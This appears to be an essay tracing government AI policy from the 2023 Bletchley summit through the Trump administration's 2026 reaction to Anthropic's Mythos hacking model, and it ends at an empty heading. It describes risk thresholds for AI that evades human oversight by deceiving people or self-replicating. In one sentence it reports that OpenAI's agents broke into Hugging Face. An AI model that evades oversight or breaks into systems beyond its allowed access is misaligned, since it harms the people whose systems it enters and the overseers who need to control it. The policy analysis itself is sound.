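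Industry figures and policymakers had hoped that the forums would lead to major legislation in 2024. That May, the four senators instead published a roadmap that left committees to draft the laws and called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Congress passed no general law on advanced AI that year. The forums gave senators a chance to become better informed, but didn't produce a bill they could pass while the subject had their attention.

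### Who pays the advisers?

If advisers matter this much, it also matters who pays them. In an October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, a major funder of work on AI risk, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

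Bordelon complains in the article that the network pushed policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of their agenda, possibly at the expense of other worries, and that this could benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* quotes Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, who argued that if the government required licences for powerful models, only a few large companies could meet the terms.

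The fellowships came from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had started with $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon's defenders say it fills a real gap. Congress has struggled to keep up with new technology, and Horizon trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said Horizon was a separate organisation and dismissed the concern that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

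Levine's reply doesn't fully answer the first complaint. A funder can affect what fellows believe without choosing them individually, if the programme it pays for mostly attracts people who already share its concerns. But there is little sign that worries about extinction crowded out everything else in 2023. Schumer devoted one of his nine forums to doomsday scenarios, and Biden's order covered a long list of present harms.

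The complaint about helping AI companies is plausible for licensing, which would burden small firms more than OpenAI. But a rule can help large companies and still reduce the danger, as drug approval arguably does. Some campaigners have the opposite worry. A commenter on *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. She argues that many of these funders won't support public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence by doing so.

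Technology money also pays for government staff. Politico reported in 2022 that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, was helping to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration. In London, both Clifford and Hogarth were technology investors. It would be inconsistent to object to advisers funded by people who fear AI but accept those funded by people who made fortunes from technology, or the reverse. In both cases, it matters whether the funder had any say in who got the job and whether the office receiving the help knew who was paying.

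None of this shows how much influence the fellows had. Offices that take AI fellows are probably already more interested in AI, so even if they did more on AI, the fellows may not be the reason. Reed, who did more than anyone to shape Biden's AI policy, was a veteran Democratic policy adviser, not a fellow.

### What does the order of events show?

The scientists' extinction statement came out after the British taskforce and the meeting with the three executives, so it can't explain either. It could have contributed to the summit. When Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic" and the statement was about a week old, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Earlier warnings, such as the March open letter asking for a pause, could have influenced the taskforce.

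Advisers alone can't explain the timing. Phillips's team had heard frightening things from AI researchers while Johnson was prime minister, but the subject didn't take off until after November 2022. The British taskforce followed ChatGPT's release by about five months. Biden and Sunak led different parties in different countries, and both made AI a priority in the same year, which also suggests a common cause. (They weren't entirely independent, since Biden backed Sunak's summit and agreed to send his vice-president.)

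A wish for a legacy probably influenced Sunak. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the Bletchley AI summit actually achieve?*, describes the summit as an attempt both to make Britain a major player in AI and to secure Sunak's place in history. That wish helps explain why he chose to gather world leaders at a famous wartime site, which he could do in six months, rather than pursue a slow and technical law. It explains less well why he picked AI, since a prime minister who wants to be remembered has many causes to choose from. He may have chosen AI because he believed it was important.

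ChatGPT's fame was probably the main reason that leaders paid attention when they did, but it doesn't explain what they chose to do. A government could have responded with guidance for schools on cheating or help for people who might lose their jobs. France, Germany and Canada had ChatGPT too, but Britain was the first to set up a public body to test advanced models for catastrophic risks. Britain had DeepMind in London, a prime minister who was already interested in technology, and advisers who knew the companies and had a proposal ready by April. We can't tell from a single case how much each of these mattered, but the taskforce is the strongest evidence of the advisers' influence, because it came before both the meeting and the statement that people usually credit.

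## Why did the agreement of 2023 fade and divide?

In February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley, governments met in Paris for another AI summit, and the American vice president told them he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Sunak and Biden had both left office by then. A year later in New Delhi, 90 countries signed a declaration on AI that doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk".

Some of the same governments were still warning, in the same weeks, that humans might lose control of AI, which suggests they had not stopped believing in the danger.

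### From Seoul to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the widest statement | Its closest approach to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Potentially catastrophic risks |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Thresholds for "severe risks", including AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and blocs, including China but not the US or UK | AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" |
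| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, UK and China | "Potential security aspects" of AI |

The decline didn't start straight after Bletchley. At Seoul, ministers agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for when an AI model's capabilities would pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These capabilities included evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without human help. The commitment was more specific about loss of control than most politicians have been.

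But fewer governments joined. China attended the ministers' meetings without joining the agreement, as MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports. Leaders from only ten countries and the EU had signed a separate declaration the day before, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

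France changed both the subject and the size of the event. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the British had capped attendance at 100 people, while President Emmanuel Macron invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and wanted to convey optimism. He announced more than €109 billion of investment in French AI. CSIS concludes that safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is slightly too strong, because the signatories did call for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025), though they set no thresholds or tests for this.

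The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to diversity and the environment. A British spokesperson complained that it didn't "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, had also urged countries not to sign because it found the text too vague. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show whether the governments that refused thought the declaration went too far or not far enough.

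Vance's speech was less ambiguous. He said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," and added that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (*JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that he warned "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry.

The United States signed the declaration in New Delhi, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls noteworthy after the American refusal to sign in Paris. The declaration contained little for the Americans to object to. Its text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), mostly concerns access to AI, skills and economic development. It repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary, and its section on security favours "industry-led voluntary measures".

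Some of this blandness comes from the number of signatories, since a text that the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Ukraine can all sign is unlikely to contain much. That can't be the whole explanation, because 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley (all but Nigeria and Turkey) also signed in New Delhi, and they could have published something stronger among themselves. Signing a weak text in 2026 doesn't retract a stronger one from 2023, but it shows what governments had chosen to focus on at the summit.

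### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Three days after the Paris summit, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

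None of these examples involves loss of control, but Kyle also warned in Munich that losing control of AI would be catastrophic. Ten days later he told Parliament that the risks might come not only from people misusing AI models but "from the models themselves", and that the country must not ignore them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In the same statement, reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he tied the institute to the government's plan for growth, writing that none of the promised prosperity was possible without mitigating AI's risks.

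The new name may have been a retreat, or a way to protect the institute's work from a government that mainly wanted growth. Kyle's statements fit the second reading somewhat better. If the government did retreat, it was by becoming less willing to impose requirements on companies.

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Here the new name matched the administration's speeches much more closely. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, a speech in New Delhi, the director of the White House science office welcomed the move from talk of AI safety to AI action and then AI impact, but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic (Kratsios, 2026). He thought too many international forums still had an "atmosphere of fear".

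### The fight over state laws

In the United States, the argument then moved to who should be allowed to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried and failed to attach a similar clause to the annual defence bill that autumn. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

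The 99 to 1 vote is weak evidence of how senators saw catastrophic risk, even though it resembled the cross-party agreement campaigners had hoped for. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to keep the clause, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Others objected because they believed in states' rights or wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. The House vote is no better as evidence, since members were voting on an enormous budget. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was in it.

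The episode shows that AI was not yet an ordinary party issue in 2025. The bar failed even though the White House and the technology industry wanted it and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

### How does an issue acquire a party?

Besides surveying state legislators, Jacobson and colleagues studied the hearings, debates and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They looked for four things that might trigger a partisan response: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy field it is attached to.

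Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that helps judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It had a difficult start, and each of the four triggers contributed to what followed.

Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased. One Republican representative denied that it was, and a spokesman for defence attorneys called bias "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the real unfairness of cash bail. The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then shifted his emphasis to secrecy. He argued that, whatever one thought about race, nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor.

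The original bill required proof that the software was free of bias. That would have been hard to prove, and people would have argued about what bias meant. After the bill narrowly passed its committee, Chaney dropped this requirement but kept a duty to open the records to the public, with no exception for trade secrets.

The bill's main outside champion was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. These companies lose business if software persuades judges to release more people without bail. Republicans who would normally listen to an industry's warning against regulation heard this industry ask for it. A computer science professor also testified.

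Criminal justice divides the parties, so Chaney presented the bill as being about technology and society. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms to make Medicaid decisions. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested because the state had already faced legal trouble over algorithms.

The final bill passed unanimously in a Republican-dominated legislature. It was also much weaker than the original, because the state no longer had to show that the software treated people fairly.

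In Colorado, the vote on a 2021 law on insurers' use of algorithms split along party lines. Supporters defined the problem as racial discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favour, and ten insurance associations were among the opponents. The division was milder in Illinois. A 2019 law requiring companies to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews passed easily with support from both parties, but a block of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment requiring some companies to report applicants' race.

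These cases make the triggers plausible, but they can't show which one was responsible, because in Idaho all four changed at roughly the same time. The study also covers only laws that passed, so it leaves out bills that partisanship killed. Division didn't grow steadily across the cases either. Colorado's 2022 law on facial recognition was stricter than the insurance law in some ways and still won more Republican votes. All six academics who testified supported it, and the only opposing witnesses were a trade association and one facial recognition company.

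Jacobson and colleagues' claim that the bipartisan window narrowed after 2022 therefore rests mostly on polling and on later events, such as the Paris summit and the renaming of the American institute. They cite an overview by Dreksler and colleagues (2025) as evidence that the public is increasingly divided by party over how to govern AI. The evidence from officials is less clear. Among local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues, the partisan gap on whether to regulate AI halved from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023, because Republicans' views shifted more. By the 2026 midterms, voters in both parties opposed new data centres near their homes.

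### Why AI safety was easy to polarise

Nobody has run the four triggers through a debate on extinction risk, but the legislators' survey from the winter of 2021–22 suggests what might happen. Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to call AI's risks a major concern. They disagreed about what to do:

- 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans.
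- Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own expertise in AI.
- Republicans ranked private companies much higher as people to listen to, while Democrats ranked international bodies and the federal government higher.

The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. The gap on formal regulation, for instance, could plausibly be from about 12 to 46 points.

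Loss of control had the advantage of being a new problem that wasn't associated with either party. But the response of 2023 consisted largely of summits, a government institute staffed by experts, and an executive order that also dealt with civil rights. Republicans in the survey liked these tools and associations least. When Kratsios attacked "risk-focused obsessions", his examples were climate and equity. A Republican could reject the whole response without having an opinion on whether humans can control a superintelligence.

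If this is right, calling the subject "security" should help with Republicans, and Kyle's renaming looks like a sensible tactic for any government that has to deal with Washington. But success isn't guaranteed, because people who care about national security may respond to a dangerous technology by wanting more of it. In the same survey, 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits.

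### Did new governments cause the change?

If elections were the main cause, governments that changed hands should have turned away from AI safety and the others should have carried on. The United States fits this pattern well. Trump revoked Biden's order in his first month back in office, and Vance spoke in Paris three weeks after the inauguration.

A change of government doesn't explain Britain's shift well. Labour came to power promising binding rules on the most powerful models, which was more than Sunak had offered, so the change of party should have strengthened the policy. But the new government put AI at the centre of its plans for growth and dropped its predecessor's caution, according to BusinessCloud. Macron was president of France throughout, and his government signed the Bletchley declaration and then hosted the Paris summit that moved on from it. Ursula von der Leyen also led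 the European Commission throughout, and she told the Paris summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

### China, lobbyists and money

Fear of losing to China should make leaders resist limits that might slow their own companies, especially when China looks close behind. The timing fits this explanation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, and investors panicked. Trump's AI Action Plan, released later that year, was explicitly a strategy for winning the AI race.

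However, the Paris declaration wouldn't have slowed anyone down, and China signed it, so refusing to sign gave the United States no advantage over China. Fear of falling behind China explains American hostility to binding limits much better than it explains the refusal to sign a non-binding declaration. That fear also existed in 2023, when Sunak invited China to Bletchley anyway.

The effect of lobbying is harder to assess because a politician may agree with industry for her own reasons. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and noted how well it matched the Chamber's goals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was equally enthusiastic in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. But their praise doesn't show who influenced the speech. The industry wasn't united either, since Dario Amodei called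 the Paris summit a "missed opportunity".

The bar on state laws is a better test of lobbying, because companies wanted it and politicians had other reasons to refuse. The companies lost in Congress, then got part of what they wanted from the president, who could act without 60 votes in the Senate. This suggests that lobbying worked better on a few people at the top than on a legislature, at least in 2025.

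The hope of economic growth explains the change in more countries than any other explanation does. If it is right, governments will play down danger when they have investment to attract, whichever party is in charge and whatever China does. France had €109 billion of investment, and the European Commission was promoting a total of €200 billion. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, puts the boost to India at $200 billion. TIME described both the Paris and New Delhi summits as partly trade fairs. Kratsios said that four American companies would spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. A host who wants a share of that money has a reason not to devote the summit to whether AI might kill everyone.

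Governments wanted growth in 2023 as well. Britain's white paper that March proposed light regulation to attract AI companies, and the summit came only eight months later. So perhaps the agreement of 2023 was the exception, and governments went back to their usual priorities once the shock of ChatGPT wore off.

Wanting growth is a defensible reason to worry less about AI. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks fear held back for decades. Countries that built fewer reactors often burned more coal and gas, and air pollution kills people every year. He also argued that a focus on safety protects large companies from competitors and shuts poorer countries out. If the severe risks are speculative, these are serious harms to accept for very little benefit. But Kratsios assumed in his speech that they are speculative, and didn't argue for it.

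### What should a politician conclude when nothing happens?

Leaders had heard in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. By the Paris summit, 21 months after the extinction statement, no disaster had happened. New models had also disappointed some observers. In its July 2025 commentary, Brookings described GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, as only a "modest" improvement and said the model still made up answers about 37% of the time.

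How much the quiet after May 2023 should have reassured politicians depends on how high a near-term risk they thought the warnings described. Suppose a minister that month thought it equally likely that the warnings were right and that there was no danger at all. If she took the warnings to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, 21 months without one should lower her belief in them only from 50% to 49.6%, because she should expect that outcome either way. If she took them to mean a 50% chance within two years, her belief should fall to about 35%.

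The extinction statement gave no date, so it was closer to the first kind of warning. But a politician who remembers a frightening headline may forget that it had no date. When a prominent warning has no timetable, people assume one, and the warners lose credibility when that date passes, even though most of them never predicted it.

If this explanation is right, concern should return after a serious incident or a frightening new model. The other explanations mostly don't predict that, since Trump, the race with China and the money were all still there in 2026. Yet officials in Trump's administration became concerned about Mythos that spring. This supports the explanation, but it can't account for how fast and hostile the American turn was in early 2025. The speed and hostility seem to have come from the new administration, while hopes of growth made many other governments happy to go along.

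### Where the concern survived

The first full edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, which had more than a hundred contributors, came out shortly before the Paris summit. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, spent the week of the summit at the side events, some of which were about loss of control. Kyle, a Labour minister, cited the report to Parliament that month when he warned about the models themselves, even though a Conservative prime minister had organised the summit where it was commissioned.

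Many of the companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul followed through and published their plans, according to CSIS, but none presented them in Paris, where they showed off new products instead. China announced a new body in response to calls for a Chinese safety institute.

American states went further and passed laws. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A year later he signed a milder one, which requires the largest developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. New York's law followed that December. Democrats run both states, so these laws are evidence that recognition of the risk survived, but not that both parties shared it.

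Sunak and Biden could move fast in 2023 because few people had to agree, and their work was easy to undo for the same reason. Neither left a law on advanced AI, which a successor would have needed a legislature to repeal. Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, and had a political reason to because it was his opponent's. At Bletchley, governments had seen one another acknowledge the danger, but within fifteen months several of the people who had done so had left office, and their successors had made no such promise. The British institute survived because it had staff and money and was useful to the next minister.

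## What changed minds in the Trump administration in 2026?

In 2025 the Trump administration treated warnings about AI mainly as an obstacle to American growth. Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, attacked a "doomer industrial complex", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

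In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House still proposed giving American AI companies largely free rein, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. By early May, officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release, an idea some of them had mocked under Biden.

### Spring 2026, day by day

The warning that changed this came from a company the administration was fighting in court. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. In February Trump wrote that the government "will not do business with them again". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then tried to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, an unprecedented move against an American company, according to Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic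 CEO* (2026).

Even so, Anthropic discussed the hacking abilities of its new model, Mythos, with US officials before releasing it, as it said in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*. A White House briefing on the latest models then helped alarm Vance. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), describes the call he held afterwards with the heads of the biggest AI companies. He told them that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle, and said, "We all need to work together on this." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also joined the call.

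The date of the call is unclear. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent questioned technology executives a week before Mythos was released, which would be around 31 March. The Journal puts the call in April, and TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* puts it in the same week as a report that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which would be after the release. CNBC named the heads of two security firms among the participants, but not Elon Musk, whom the Journal named. There may have been two calls, or reporters may have dated the same call differently. If the earlier date is right, Vance was worried before Anthropic officially announced Mythos.

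On Tuesday 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it wouldn't release it to the public, because it could surpass human experts at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair the flaws in important software before anyone attacked it.

The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The bankers were already in Washington for a trade group's board meeting. According to OODA Loop, one person told Bloomberg that the summons arrived around a dinner early that week, so the Treasury probably knew about Mythos before Anthropic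 announced it. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) came out on the second day of the release, so GZERO Media must be wrong to put the meeting three days after it. Most accounts of these weeks rely on anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the bank meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

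On 17 April, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Amodei. A Trump adviser told Axios' *Scoop* that everyone was complaining about the dispute with Anthropic, so it was up to Wiles to hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t". Both sides called the meeting productive. When reporters asked Trump about it, he said "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

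A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that by 29 April, officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's label. Meanwhile, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models for testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration had removed the word "safety" from the center's name less than a year earlier.

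### Why did this danger register?

Mythos had already done some of the things officials were afraid of. It reportedly found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system, and in the Linux kernel, which runs many of the world's servers. In one test, Anthropic's security team compromised a web browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, called it a "step up" from earlier ones, and found that it could exploit systems with weak security. That finding doesn't show how Mythos would do against a well-defended bank.

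The danger was also close. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow in another year to eighteen months. By early May OpenAI had previewed a model with similar hacking abilities, so the first part of his forecast soon came true. The 2023 extinction statement gave no date, so politicians had no similar chance to check it.

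Bessent himself connected the warning to banks; none of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank in particular. That connection gave the warning an audience that could act on it, since banks can repair their software. Vance's references to small-town hospitals and water plants had a similar advantage, because politicians can easily picture one in their own district.

Officials also heard the warning from people they trusted. A source quoted in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said Bessent has a reputation among companies as a "sober actor", and Wiles was receptive when he told her what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Sacks, a prominent critic of Anthropic, called the company's claims about hacking "more on the real side". His agreement is better evidence than an ally's would be, because he had spent the previous year accusing people who warned about AI of fearmongering.

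The proposed remedy, giving defenders the most capable model first, also helped because it didn't require anyone to slow AI down. This suited an administration that wanted American companies to build the most capable models. In Kingdon's terms, the problem came with a solution that the people in power already liked.

But perhaps the administration warmed to Anthropic because it wanted the product. GZERO Media suggests this as a possible reason for the friendlier tone after 17 April, and one official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models. Another official complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". The objection to giving 70 more companies access also partly fits, since the White House said it was worried that Anthropic wouldn't have enough computing power left for its government customers.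 The bank meeting is harder to explain this way, because Bessent and Powell didn't need to alarm bankers to get the Treasury access to Mythos.

We can't tell from one episode which of these features mattered most, because they all appeared at once. Famous scientists had been warning about extinction since 2023, with little effect on this administration. Nobody could demonstrate extinction in a test or tell a bank what to repair.

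### Who was in charge?

A few powerful officials were worried, but their worry didn't quickly lead to a policy. The White House chose Cairncross to lead its response to Mythos, and other officials resented how tightly he controlled it. Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure, while Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. On 21 May, 44 days after Anthropic's announcement, the White House again delayed an executive order on AI (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026, *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*).

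These accounts come mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom presumably took sides. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. The quarrel may also have stemmed partly from a disagreement over what the order should do. In early May, Hassett compared the expected review to the approval process for new drugs. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an ally of the administration, objected that this would upend Trump's "pro-growth AI policy". On the day Hassett spoke, Wiles posted that "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" would drive safe deployment. Even an adviser with undisputed control would have had to decide whether the government could hold back a model.

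The officials who had designed the 2025 policy were also leaving. Sacks had moved to an advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan, who had worked on the policy with him, planned to leave by the end of June. A senior adviser to Cairncross also planned to leave that summer. These departures left the government with less technical expertise when it needed it most.

Yet in June the administration acted within days against a single company, Anthropic. According to Herrera's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, prompted the action. Amazon took its concerns about safety problems at Anthropic to Bessent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models went offline. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could eventually extend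 to other companies.

An executive order on all advanced models needed several offices to agree, while Lutnick could sign a letter by himself. So the feud seems to have slowed general rules much more than action in particular cases. This is a risky way to govern AI, even from the standpoint of someone very worried about it, because a company can't know in advance how to avoid such a letter. Critics of the planned reviews had already warned that officials might use them to punish companies or extract favours. The model review that followed in August was voluntary.

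### What did Trump think?

Most of the people who changed course in the spring were Trump's advisers. Trump himself spent September dismissing warnings about AI, which had grown louder since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Amodei called for slower development. He called the warnings a "hoax" several times and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He said in mid-September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 22 September he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

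His government then did several things that are hard to square with the view that the whole subject was a hoax:

- In late September, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* covers.
- On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, independent auditors and oversight by their boards. Trump also planned a board of ten people to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).
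- On 4 October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and Bessent are also members, as Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, notes.
- On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That is Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
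- On 3 December, the task force and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The danger Trump acted on may have been different from the one he called a hoax. In Shenzhen he described AI as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that required care, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. If he meant hackers, he could take them seriously and still dismiss the idea that AI might kill everyone.

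He also had a political reason to sign something. The accord came five weeks before the midterms, when many voters thought AI was developing too fast, and it cost the government nothing. But he could have let it lapse after the election. Instead, his officials met the companies a month after the vote and agreed deadlines, which is modest evidence that at least some of these officials wanted the accord to work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, but the December commitments were still only promises.

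Trump's choice of words makes his views harder to interpret. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in documents where the law allows it. The term normally refers to a kind of AI that nobody has built, but Trump's usage covers existing chatbots. So his remark that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" isn't clearly an endorsement of the technology campaigners want to ban. His usage does make their job harder, because voters could now take a ban on superintelligence to mean a ban on ChatGPT. The order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*.

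### The argument about China and growth

Trump says he resists rules because America is in a race. *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, on the government's website, argues that whichever country has the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

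This is a serious argument, and the Mythos episode partly supports it. Anthropic could withhold its model because nobody else had one as good. GZERO Media cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese language models were about seven months behind American ones. Suppose a company holds back a model for three months so that hospitals and banks can repair their software. If the American lead is seven months, they finish the repairs four months before a Chinese equivalent appears, but if it is two months, attackers could have the equivalent a month before the repairs are done. Someone who cares only about safety could therefore still want America to stay well ahead. In November Bessent similarly argued that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

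A government in the lead also has good reason to distrust international limits, because it gives up the most by agreeing to them and needs to know that its rival isn't secretly ignoring them. The growth from AI is valuable too. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). If he is right, delay also harms people, such as patients who get a new drug a few years late.

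But this is a better argument against a long pause than against testing. A month of tests before release would leave most of a seven-month lead intact, particularly if the company could keep training its next model in the meantime. The argument also depends on whoever builds the most capable AI being able to control it. If they couldn't, it would matter much less who had won. Trump evidently thinks such a loss of control is very unlikely, and someone who agrees with him should worry more about China. He and the people he calls negative forces disagree mostly about how likely it is.

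Trump's government has also been less hostile to cooperation with China than his speeches suggest. On 29 September, days after agreeing the incident channel, he said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI. On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Nine days later, Trump told the Shenzhen summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These positions are compatible if the dialogue only involves swapping information. Neither side has accepted a limit on what it can build. Just before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

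### Cyber misuse or loss of control?

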